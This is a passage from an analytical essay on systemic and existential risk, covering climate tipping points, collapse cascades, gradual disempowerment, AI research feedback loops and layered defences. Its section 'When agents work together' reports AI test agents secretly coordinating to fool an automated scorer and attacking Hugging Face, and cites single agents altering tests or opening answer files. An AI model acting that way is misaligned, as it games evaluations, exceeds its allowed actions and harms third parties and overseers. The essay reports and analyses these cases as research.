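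In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested how far the answer depends on such choices by applying the same approach to several temperature records and several ways of inferring the circulation from them. The estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065, and they concluded that the uncertainties are too large to predict a tipping time from historical data. Old temperature records have many gaps, and the methods used to fill them can change the variance. Sea surface temperatures may also be a poor guide to the circulation. Jens Terhaar and colleagues inferred the circulation from heat exchange between ocean and air instead, and reported in 2025 that it hadn't declined since the 1960s.

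The circulation could still collapse. Ben-Yami and colleagues criticise the predicted date, not the possibility, and climate models that simulate the ocean's physics give mixed results. Jonathan Baker and colleagues subjected 34 of these models to extreme warming or extra fresh water. They reported in 2025 that the circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Later that year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that the northern part of the circulation usually shut down after 2100 in longer simulations with high emissions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Drijfhout and colleagues call it a shutdown even when a weak, shallow flow remains.

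A circulation that is still strong in 2100 under high emissions would refute the Ditlevsens' forecast, but the forecast will be hard to test before then. If their probable collapse dates form roughly a bell curve, the chance of reaching 2040 without a collapse is more than 80%. Someone who thinks a collapse is impossible this century puts that chance at 100%, so fifteen years without a collapse would shift the odds toward that view by a factor of only about 1.2.

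Researchers could run a quicker test on simulated oceans. They could give the dating method 150 years of surface temperatures from many climate simulations, without revealing in which ones the flow later collapses, and count the false alarms, missed collapses and errors in the dates. The baseline could be a forecast that ignores variance and autocorrelation and only extends the trend in the strength of the flow. If the method couldn't beat this baseline with complete records from a simulated ocean, there would be little reason to trust it with ships' thermometer readings from 1870.

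## Could a chain of smaller crises end in extinction or permanent collapse?

A country can go through riots, a food crisis or a revolution without its people coming anywhere near extinction. Even if crises spread as systemic researchers fear, they may stop well short of an existential catastrophe. In Bostrom's sense of the term, four things have to happen:

1. A shock hits part of the global system.
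2. The shock sets off a cascade of further failures.
3. The cascade grows into a global collapse.
4. The survivors die out or never rebuild.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If they are 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the chance of a global collapse (the first three steps) is 1%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe (all four) is 0.1%. The four numbers are hypothetical, but the results match the two figures Ord gave for climate change.

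Multiplying probabilities like this can easily produce an answer that is too low. The estimate for the third step has to assume that the cascade is already under way, grain stocks are low and governments have stopped trusting each other. A global collapse is much more likely under those conditions than under today's.

Climate change is the best hazard on which to test the argument, because people on both sides have explained their reasons in detail.

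### The case for concern

In *Assessing Climate Change’s Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021) concede that nobody can verify the claim that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity. They offer a framework for assessing the threat and use it to describe "global systems death spirals", in which failing ecosystems and failing societies damage each other. For example, farmers whose crops fail might clear more forest, which could make the region drier and ruin more crops.

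*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives four reasons for concern about climate change. Climate change played a part in the fall of some past societies and in all five great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain food, water and financial systems so badly that they fail together. It could also leave humanity too weak to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

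Kemp and colleagues propose a research programme but don't estimate a probability. They define a global catastrophe as the death of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply, a higher threshold than the 10% Arnscheidt and colleagues use. They avoid the usual definition of existential risk, which they call deeply ambiguous.

### How large would the shock be?

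Kemp and colleagues expected the world to warm by 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100 on its course at the time. They also discuss feedbacks that could make it hotter, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost. In one simulation, the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean broke up, which added about 8°C. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) points out that this happened at a carbon dioxide level of 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's.

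Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study such outcomes, but think implausible ones already get too much attention. The highest-emission scenarios accounted for about half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. Burgess and colleagues consider 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming a more plausible high-end case. In the comments under *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Halstead similarly expected about 2.5°C, with a 1–5% chance of 4°C.

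Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answer that moderate emissions could still cause high temperatures if the Earth responds more strongly than expected, or if emissions continue long after 2100. They add that a catastrophe doesn't require extreme warming. It also depends on the damage that warming does, how fragile societies are and how people respond. Counting emissions and the Earth's response, that makes five layers. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them doesn't is

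1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The arithmetic is correct, but the 5% applies only if one bad surprise is enough to cause a catastrophe. If it takes two, such as unusually strong warming and unusually fragile governments, the same 99% gives about 0.1%. Kemp and colleagues note that the layers aren't independent. If bad surprises tend to occur together, the 5% is too high and the 0.1% is too low. The 99% is also only an illustration.

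Burgess and colleagues also warn that exaggeration does harm, and say that fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. Kemp and colleagues reply that research on nuclear winter helped disarmament. Neither point helps to decide whether an estimate is right, because both concern how people use it.

The Breakthrough Institute's opinion essay *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* reports that most worst-case estimates of warming by 2100 are now 3°C or less, and criticizes activists for simply moving the threshold for catastrophe from 5°C to 3°C. That criticism would be fair to anyone who gave no reason for the move. Kemp and colleagues give a reason, but their case now depends much more on the fragility of societies than on the temperature.

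### Would the damage cascade?

Halstead's main evidence was economic. When researchers add up the expected damage to farming, coasts, health and so on, they typically find that climate change makes the world 1–5% poorer than it would otherwise be, but still richer than it is today. Burgess and colleagues put the loss at about 2–15% for 2100. Even in a pessimistic scenario, they expect income per person to more than double in most countries. Someone who loses 15% of a doubled income still has 70% more than today.

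Futerman replied that these models work well only in conditions close to the present. He thought they missed the heavy tail, the small but significant chance of damage far above the average. Suppose two economists agree that the loss is as likely to be above 5% of GDP as below it. One uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which puts the chance of losing more than half of GDP at about 3 in a million. The other assumes that a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare, which puts it at 1 in 200. Hardly any data exist to show which curve is right.

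Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that high uncertainty makes climate change more likely to be a global catastrophic risk. He traces much of the uncertainty to complex interactions at moderate levels of warming. This reasoning works only if the range of uncertainty includes catastrophic outcomes. For example, being unsure whether a loss will be 2% or 15% is no reason to expect a loss of 80%.

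Halstead accepted that the models handle some extremes badly, including tipping points. But he had also read the research on the effects of particular tipping points, such as the loss of ice sheets or of the Atlantic circulation, and found nothing close to an existential catastrophe. He added that the economist Martin Weitzman's well-known warning about extreme damage rested partly on a real chance of more than 6°C of warming, which now looks much less likely. Extreme temperatures are therefore less of a worry than before, but Futerman's heavy tail also included the vulnerability of civilisation, which is much harder to measure.

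The best-studied route to a cascade is harvest failure. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of four of the world's main maize suppliers. It estimates that the chance of all four losing more than 10% of their crop in the same year is 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. Those figures assume that nobody breeds more heat-tolerant maize. Futerman also mentioned simultaneous harvest failures as a plausible route to catastrophe.

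Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood have come closest to supplying the worked example that Halstead asked for. They used 41 studies to draw a diagram of how climate change, food shortages, conflict, migration and deaths affect one another. In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) describe it as an empirical assessment of one very worrying cascade. However, the arrows in such a diagram don't show how strong each effect is. Over five links, a disturbance shrinks to less than 0.3% of its original size if each link passes on 30% of what it receives, but grows more than sevenfold if each link enlarges it by 50%.

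Halstead cited the fall in deaths from weather disasters as a sign of growing resilience, and it is also relevant to this step. The Breakthrough Institute estimates that the death rate from these disasters fell by a factor of 25 or more over roughly a century, while the world warmed by almost 1.5°C. But the main maize exporters never all lost a tenth of their crop in the same year during that century.

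### From regional to global collapse

Kemp and colleagues expect any collapse to begin in one region and spread to larger scales. They estimate that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today. Many of these places already have unstable governments. The estimate uses a high-emission scenario that Burgess and colleagues reject.

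There have been many regional collapses in the past. Halstead agreed that climate change had contributed to some of them, but gave several reasons not to expect the same today. Most of those cases involved cooling, and most of the harm came through farming, which used to employ nearly everyone and now employs a minority. He also said that the connection between climate and social turmoil no longer holds by the Industrial Revolution. Futerman accepted that farming has become more resilient, but thought that a more connected world might be more fragile in other ways. Kemp and colleagues also advise caution about premodern cases.

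Larger datasets have begun to replace hand-picked examples. In 2023 Marten Scheffer, Kemp and others analysed how long hundreds of premodern states lasted and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation, then levelled off. This suggests that states lose resilience as they age. But a state can also end when a neighbour conquers it or a new dynasty takes over, which the people who farm its land may hardly notice.

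The record of past regional collapses can lead us to underestimate or overestimate the danger of a global one. Past societies could usually draw on help from outside, which a global collapse would rule out. Most of their people also grew their own food, so they depended less on a working state than people in modern cities do. But a single drought could ruin an ancient kingdom, whereas the modern world has farmland in many climates and copies of its knowledge almost everywhere. Historians can estimate how often regions collapse, but that doesn't show how likely a regional collapse is to become global.

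Global shocks are better evidence for this step, although there are few of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins estimate that the 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population. It struck during the First World War, when several empires were breaking up, but there was no global collapse. The world then had fewer of the long supply chains that worry systemic risk researchers, so this case is less reassuring about food and electricity than about disease and war.

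### Would the survivors recover?

Archaeologists have some direct evidence about recovery. In 2024 Philip Riris and colleagues compared the rises and falls of prehistoric populations around the world over 30,000 years. Populations that had been through frequent downturns were better at withstanding later ones and recovering from them. This is encouraging, but these populations were regional and fed themselves without fertiliser factories or global trade.

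The Americas after 1492 are a harsher example. By one estimate, epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population. The survivors' descendants still live there, so a population can lose nine people in ten without going extinct. But Europeans took most of the land, so nobody can tell whether the survivors would have rebuilt their states if left alone.

Whether a collapse would be permanent also depends on what survivors would have to rebuild. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could do it again. Industrialisation began only once and then spread, so there is much less historical evidence that it would happen a second time, even without the shortage of easily reached fuel that Arnscheidt and colleagues describe.

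Extinction would be even harder to cause. In one study cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, a nuclear war between Russia and America kills more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. About 3 billion would still survive. Other modellers expect much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that total extinction is "a very high bar", even for several threats combined.

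Futerman and Halstead also disagreed about the mass extinctions. Futerman cited research linking rapid temperature change to extinction rates, mainly among sea animals. Halstead replied that large climate changes over the past 160 million years had not raised the extinction rate, and that the worst extinction, at the end of the Permian period, involved much more warming and volcanic gases that have no modern equivalent. Neither argument is much evidence about people, who can store food and control the temperature of their homes but also depend on institutions that no other species has.

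Futerman complained that analysts such as Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill used tests that were too simple. Ord had asked whether heat would make the world uninhabitable, and MacAskill had asked whether farming would fail worldwide. These are poor tests of whether civilisation could collapse, because governments can fall while crops are still growing. They are more useful for judging whether it could recover, since survivors would need somewhere to live and farm.

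Humanity could also rebuild its industry and still lose its long-term prospects. Futerman mentioned that a collapse might affect the chance of "lock-in", in which a bad set of values or a tyrannical government becomes permanent. Past collapses offer almost no evidence about this, because no government has been permanent or ruled the whole world.

### How far apart are the estimates?

The published figures seem to disagree widely, but they measure different things.

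| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.1% | Loss of almost all of humanity's long-term potential |
| Ord | About 1% | Deep collapse of civilisation, usually followed by recovery |
| Futerman | Less than 0.01 to 2 percentage points | How much climate change adds to the total risk of extinction, collapse or a similar catastrophe |
| Superforecasters, as reported by Futerman | 1% | Extinction by 2100 that would not have happened without climate change |

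The top of Futerman's range is 20 times Ord's strict figure but only twice Ord's figure for collapse. Changing the definition of the outcome therefore cuts the largest possible gap between their estimates by a factor of ten.

Futerman also counts indirect effects. If climate change raised the risk from AI by a tenth, as in Ord's rough sketch of a risk factor, it would add about 1 percentage point of risk through AI alone. So even someone who uses Ord's strict definition could estimate a risk in the middle of Futerman's range.

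The superforecasters' 1% in the table is harder to explain, because extinction is the narrowest outcome listed. In a separate tournament, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes together. Both figures could be right only if almost every route to extinction required climate change. Results from separate exercises needn't be consistent, but the table's figure looks too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the philosopher David Thorstad considers even Ord's climate estimate too high.

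Halstead gave no number in the exchange, saying only that his estimate was very low. Futerman's range starts below 0.01, so they might agree on a figure. Futerman thought climate change was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but said Halstead had not shown that the chance was exceptionally small. He suspected that they also disagreed about whether collapse and extinction lie on a continuum. If collapse and extinction do, a past collapse is a small piece of evidence about extinction, but it is hardly relevant if extinction requires something quite different, such as a weapon that reaches every refuge.

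### What would change their minds?

Better evidence on the third step, from cascade to global collapse, would probably change Halstead's and Futerman's views most. They roughly agree about how much warming to expect, and nobody can safely observe whether humanity would recover from a global collapse. But researchers can study how far a food crisis would spread. Kemp and colleagues suggest running standard disaster scenarios through existing models, partly to estimate where severe shortages would occur or governments would respond drastically, such as by banning food exports.

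Such a test could start with a 20% loss of maize, wheat and rice in all the main exporters, and assume that governments ban exports as readily as they did in 2008. The researchers would then count how many people still lacked food after the world had used its stocks and the large share of its grain normally fed to animals. If food aid could cover the shortage, Futerman would have to lower the top of his range or name another route to collapse. If hundreds of millions of people went hungry, including many in countries with nuclear weapons, Halstead would have a much more detailed path to catastrophe than any he had found in six years. Ord's two figures might remain ten times apart either way, because the test would not examine whether the survivors could rebuild.

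## Does risk from AI build up through society as a whole?

MichaelA noted that it isn't clear whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate of existential risk from AI covers societies gradually handing power to machines. An analyst can treat a hostile superintelligence as one hazard on a list, but a gradual loss of control would happen in the economy, politics and culture at the same time.

### Many small disruptions

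*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the usual picture decisive risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects for good. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Kasirzadeh's alternative is accumulative risk, which doesn't require any single AI system to be especially powerful. Many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

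Her illustration is set in 2040. AI has filled the news with convincing fakes, made cyberattacks easier, extended surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this scenario, AI creates both the hazard and much of the vulnerability. Ord's risk factors could account for part of this, since we could ask how much the total risk would fall if people still trusted the news. But the answer wouldn't tell us how many such problems a society can withstand before an ordinary blackout becomes fatal.

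Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent, because most economies were growing again within two years.

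Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh calls the complexity an advantage because it encourages people to monitor critical thresholds and look for early warnings. However, she leaves the values of those thresholds to other work and acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate models of the feedbacks. Until someone supplies a threshold, her hypothesis fits another ten stable years as well as it fits a collapse, so it describes a route to catastrophe that people should investigate but is not yet a forecast.

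### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how risk from AI could build up without a triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep those workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies, it would have less reason to do so.

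Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human workers and managers loses business to one that doesn't, so even an employer who dislikes the trend may follow it. Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to notice it or to work together to stop it, partly because pressure on one system spreads to the others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect their incomes while companies that gain from automation spend their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

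"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people control 95% of an economy and their income grows by 2% a year, while the part that AI systems control grows by 10%. After fifty years people earn 2.7 times as much as before, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 30%. This is relative disempowerment, and it could feel like prosperity. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

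Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts contain only reinforcing feedback. In them, society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone fights back, which is not how people have usually responded to disruptive technology. There is already some evidence of resistance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that local opposition in America led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

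Kulveit and colleagues answer that resistance gets weaker as the process continues. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička's best point is therefore that major upheaval may come from people anticipating advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. Before the AI arrives, people would still have their leverage, but he doesn't show that they would use it successfully. His alternative, in which the future may branch, reverse or change abruptly, rules out even less than the scenarios he criticises.

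The missing threshold is a problem here too. Kulveit and colleagues give useful starting points by noting that labour has received around 60% of America's GDP for over a century and that consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70%, but they don't say how far either would have to fall before people could no longer recover their influence. People can also lose income without losing influence. Pensioners earn no wages, yet politicians court their votes. Many governments that live on oil revenue give citizens little say, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. A country with strong institutions might keep them after its workers lost their economic importance, at least for a while.

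### Is AI research speeding itself up?

One systemic claim about AI has become measurable. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, progress might sustain itself.

The strength of the loop is the size of each gain relative to the one before, much like R for cascades. At a strength of 0.5, a 10% gain in research productivity leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total levels off at 20%. At a strength above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if companies add no more researchers or computing power.

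Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links and multiply them:

loop strength = efficiency gained from research × capability gained from efficiency × research gained from capability

- **Efficiency from research:** A more efficient algorithm needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one estimate, efficiency has tripled each year. Research effort has roughly tripled too, so doubling the effort should eventually double efficiency.
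- **Capability from efficiency:** Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.
- **Research from capability:** Hardly any evidence exists on this link, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it would have to be. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which requires roughly 15% more effort per point.

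Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than a model the company released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. They conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

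A loop below the threshold still amplifies any boost to research. The formula for the average size of a cascade also applies here, so a strength of 0.56 multiplies the boost's eventual effect by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

The estimate is also an average over more than a year, so it could miss a recent change. For example, if the first 10 points made staff only 1.5 times as productive and the last 6 raised that to 4 times, each of those last points would have added about 18%, enough to cross the threshold.

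The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But effort has probably grown faster than that lately, which would raise the threshold again. The verdict of "not yet" therefore depends on which published estimate is used, and these differ by more than a factor of three.

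Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves:

| Measure, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's own estimate of their productivity | About 4 times higher with Claude | Self-reported, and very likely too high |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About 8 times more in mid-2026 than in 2024 | More code isn't necessarily better research |
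| How often Claude makes better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for 2025 models | Covers one part of research |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI coding tools | Up 100-fold in six months | Measures spending, and could have started close to zero |

All four have risen, and at least some of that very likely reflects real help with research. But a rise from 0.1% to 10% of computing power is also 100-fold, and it leaves 90% for everything else. Outside Anthropic, technical workers in a 2026 survey by Joel Becker estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which describes the threshold with a reproduction number like the one for epidemics, points out that current tests don't establish how much a better AI researcher speeds up later development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers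 an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges governments to find out how far companies have automated their research.

The loop could also hit a bottleneck. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only another 4.5% of the original cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress accelerates and then stalls. They also think AI might get rapidly better at writing efficient algorithms without improving much at the messier work that most of the economy depends on.

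### When agents work together

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks and had intended them to work separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

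Earlier tests had shown that single agents cheat. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that six months earlier, the typical known case was one agent changing a test or opening an answer file. Cotra, one of the investigators, had not expected the scale of the cooperation. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. An agent working alone could not have shown this behavior because it has no others to help.

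Part of the difference can arise without any new kind of behaviour. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a certain trick. A company that tests 100 agents separately has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one discovers it is about 70%, and if they can communicate, all of them may soon be using it. Testers could predict this from tests of single agents if they measured rare behaviour accurately and knew that the agents could communicate.

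METR thinks the group also achieved things that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have. If so, this would support the systemic view more strongly, but it is METR's judgement and not the result of a comparison. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records, and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The agents had also learned in training to collaborate in some situations. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the group by giving identical agents the same tasks and the same total computing power, and letting only half of them communicate.

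*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison between single AI agents and teams of agents with different roles, modelled on a consultancy and a software company. The teams achieved business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical. Anthropic, which published a summary of the work, concludes that safety research must stop assuming a single agent.

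So tests of single agents can miss what a group will do. This supports the general systemic point that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. The incident is much weaker evidence for accumulative risk, because it involved one company's agents over a few days and didn't show that society was becoming less resilient.

### Has complexity science predicted anything about AI?

In 2022, some AI safety researchers began to argue that their field should borrow from complexity science. They drew on research on industrial accidents by Perrow, La Porte and others, and recommended looking beyond a single root cause to competition, budgets and companies' safety culture. The advice was sensible, but it was an analogy that suggested which factors to examine without predicting what researchers would find.

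*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), a review, compares AI with public health and climate change. It recommends early intervention, adaptable institutions, and risk thresholds that would trigger regulation in time, but it doesn't give numerical values for those thresholds.

The review also mentions a feedback loop, training AI on text that AI has written, which researchers have tested experimentally. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and found that the results deteriorated. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then found that models could avoid this if they also kept learning from the original human data.

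The Hugging Face incident is a harder case. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that everything about such incidents had been anticipated, because Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of agents might develop dangerous abilities or goals that no individual member has. They deserve credit for predicting the right kind of danger. But they said only that it could happen, without specifying how often or with how many agents, so a 2026 without such incidents wouldn't have counted against their warning.

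The most precise systemic prediction about AI is the threshold for the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues derived it from the economics of growth, so complexity science deserves only part of the credit. The claim became testable because someone specified each link and put a number on it.

### Signs of accumulative risk

Researchers could do something similar for the slower processes that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe. Four measurements would help:

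| What to measure | Evidence for accumulative risk | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Falls by ten percentage points in a decade, and consumer spending falls as a share of GDP too | Stays near its past range while AI does much more of the work |
| Time to recover from cyberattacks and outages of similar size | Gets longer in the industries that use AI most | Stays the same or gets shorter there |
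| AI failures in one sector followed by failures in another | Become more common relative to chance | Stay about as common as chance would predict |
| Attempts to restrict AI that most voters support | Succeed less often as AI companies grow richer | Succeed as often as before |

The recovery times are the most direct test of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, because she claims that society is losing resilience, not just suffering more disruptions. If attacks doubled but hospitals and power companies restored their services twice as fast, the faster recovery would be evidence against her hypothesis, even though the number of incidents would suggest growing danger.

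The first and last rows both concern gradual disempowerment and should be read together. America's labour share has moved by a few points before for reasons unrelated to AI, and the ten-point figure in the table is a judgement. Even a large fall wouldn't show that people had lost control if they could still vote to tax AI profits and share out the money. If labour's share fell and such votes stopped having any effect, Jedlička's objection would be hard to defend.

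A research loop with a strength above 1 would be consistent with both kinds of risk. It would give institutions less time to adapt, and it would make it more likely that one company suddenly had an AI far more powerful than any other, which is how most scenarios of decisive risk begin.

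## Which decisions would change?

Suppose a government pays for a detailed map of how its food, fuel and finance depend on one another, then does exactly what it had planned to do anyway. The map may be accurate, but it hasn't made anyone safer. An approach to existential risk has practical value only if it would alter a choice:

value = chance that it alters a choice × average gain when it does

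The gain is an average because a method can also persuade people to abandon a good plan for a worse one.

Ord was in effect applying this test when he asked complex modellers for important results. In the comments under *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Haydn Belfield offered him the idea of vulnerability. Belfield said that many companies now keep spare capital and some slack in their supply chains, as well as listing hazards. Whether humanity should do the same depends on how much slack costs and how many hazards it protects against.

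### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a hazard has to get through before it can cause extinction:

- **Prevention** stops a catastrophe from starting, as good safety rules do in a laboratory that handles viruses.
- **Response** stops a catastrophe from becoming global, as when doctors detect an outbreak early and contain it.
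- **Resilience** stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making long-term recovery impossible. Isolated communities that grow their own food are an example.

If *c*, *g* and *e* are the chances that a hazard gets through the first, second and third layers, each assuming it got through the one before, then

probability of extinction = c × g × e

Halving any of the three halves the result, so a funder should compare the cost of halving each one, rather than the cost of lowering each by a percentage point. If *g* is 50% and *e* is 2%, taking one point off *e* halves the risk of extinction, while taking one point off *g* lowers it by only a fiftieth.

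For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100%, because the damage would be global almost at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend nothing on response and divide the money between deflecting asteroids and securing food. They would usually fund all three layers when all three can work, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. This applies only to large budgets, since a small budget may be spent before those improvements run out. A government that also wants to save lives in smaller disasters has a reason to spend more on prevention, which is the first layer of defence against any disaster.

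The formula covers one hazard at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't work out how to divide money between hazards, or how the layers affect each other. Travel restrictions in a pandemic, for example, could slow the search for a treatment. They do discuss risk factors that weaken the defences against many hazards at once, such as a regional war that makes governments less willing to cooperate. They point out that one disaster can disable the defences against another. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened after a terrorist attack closed one airport and diverted its flights to another. Parked planes there blocked the usual taxiing route, so pilots had to taxi along the runway, where two planes collided.

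### Halving a shared weakness

Systemic analysis would change the most decisions if many hazards got through the same weak layer. Suppose three hazards have a 2%, 1% and 0.5% chance of striking this century, and each has a 20% chance of causing collapse if it strikes. If we ignore the small chance that more than one strikes, the total risk of collapse is 3.5% × 20%, or 0.7%.

| Measure | Fall in risk, in percentage points |
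|---|---|
| Halve the largest hazard, from 2% to 1% | 1% × 20% = 0.20 |
| Halve the vulnerability to all three hazards, from 20% to 10% | 3.5% × 10% = 0.35 |
| Halve the vulnerability to the two smaller hazards only | 1.5% × 10% = 0.15 |
| Halve the vulnerability to the largest hazard, but raise it from 20% to 30% for the second | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |

Halving the shared vulnerability does the most good if it really is shared and doesn't cost too much. If it costs more than 1.75 times as much as halving the largest hazard, it removes less risk per dollar. In the last two rows, the funder is wrong about what the hazards have in common, and she would have done better to work on the largest hazard.

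We can use the same numbers to estimate the value of studying the shared vulnerability. Suppose the funder is about to halve the largest hazard, and the study has a 10% chance of persuading her to fund the measure against the vulnerability instead. If the vulnerability is shared, switching gains 0.15 points, so the study is worth an expected 0.015 points. If the measure helps only against the two smaller hazards, switching loses 0.05 points, so the study does harm if it persuades her.

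### How much do hazards have in common?

Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on what helps a region withstand a loss of sunlight, a collapse of infrastructure or a severe pandemic. Some things seem to help against all of them, including competent government, low inequality and the ability to grow enough food. Others help against one hazard and hurt against another:

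- Solar and wind power can keep a small local grid running when the national one fails, but both produce less when soot or volcanic particles block the sun.
- An old electricity grid is easier to run by hand after a cyberattack. But a country needs modern industry to make spare parts and unusual foods.
- A remote island can close its borders to a disease, but may run out of imported fuel and medicine.

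There is some data on the third conflict. During the COVID-19 pandemic, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere, even though they were generally less well prepared on paper. This is good evidence that isolation helps against a disease, but it doesn't show how islands would manage without imports for several years.

Jehn and colleagues conclude that nowhere on Earth is resilient against every global catastrophe. They listed a factor if even one document linked it to resilience, whether by observation, model or argument. Their list is therefore better evidence of what researchers have proposed than of what works.

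ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins argue that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes would also be better able to handle threats of extinction, because it would have more resources, foresight and ability to coordinate. This is plausible for institutions, since a competent government is useful in almost any disaster, but less so for equipment. The last row of the table therefore describes a real danger for anyone who buys hardware for general resilience.

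### Would a specialist have found it?

A good proposal supports systemic analysis only if someone who studied one hazard would have missed it or turned it down.

Belfield's example of New Zealand, which moves its food by road and no longer refines oil, comes from Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study how islands would cope with global catastrophes. Belfield thought a simple approach wouldn't necessarily have found this. But anyone asking how New Zealanders would eat during a nuclear winter would soon have to ask how food reaches the cities, and energy officials worry about diesel for more ordinary reasons.

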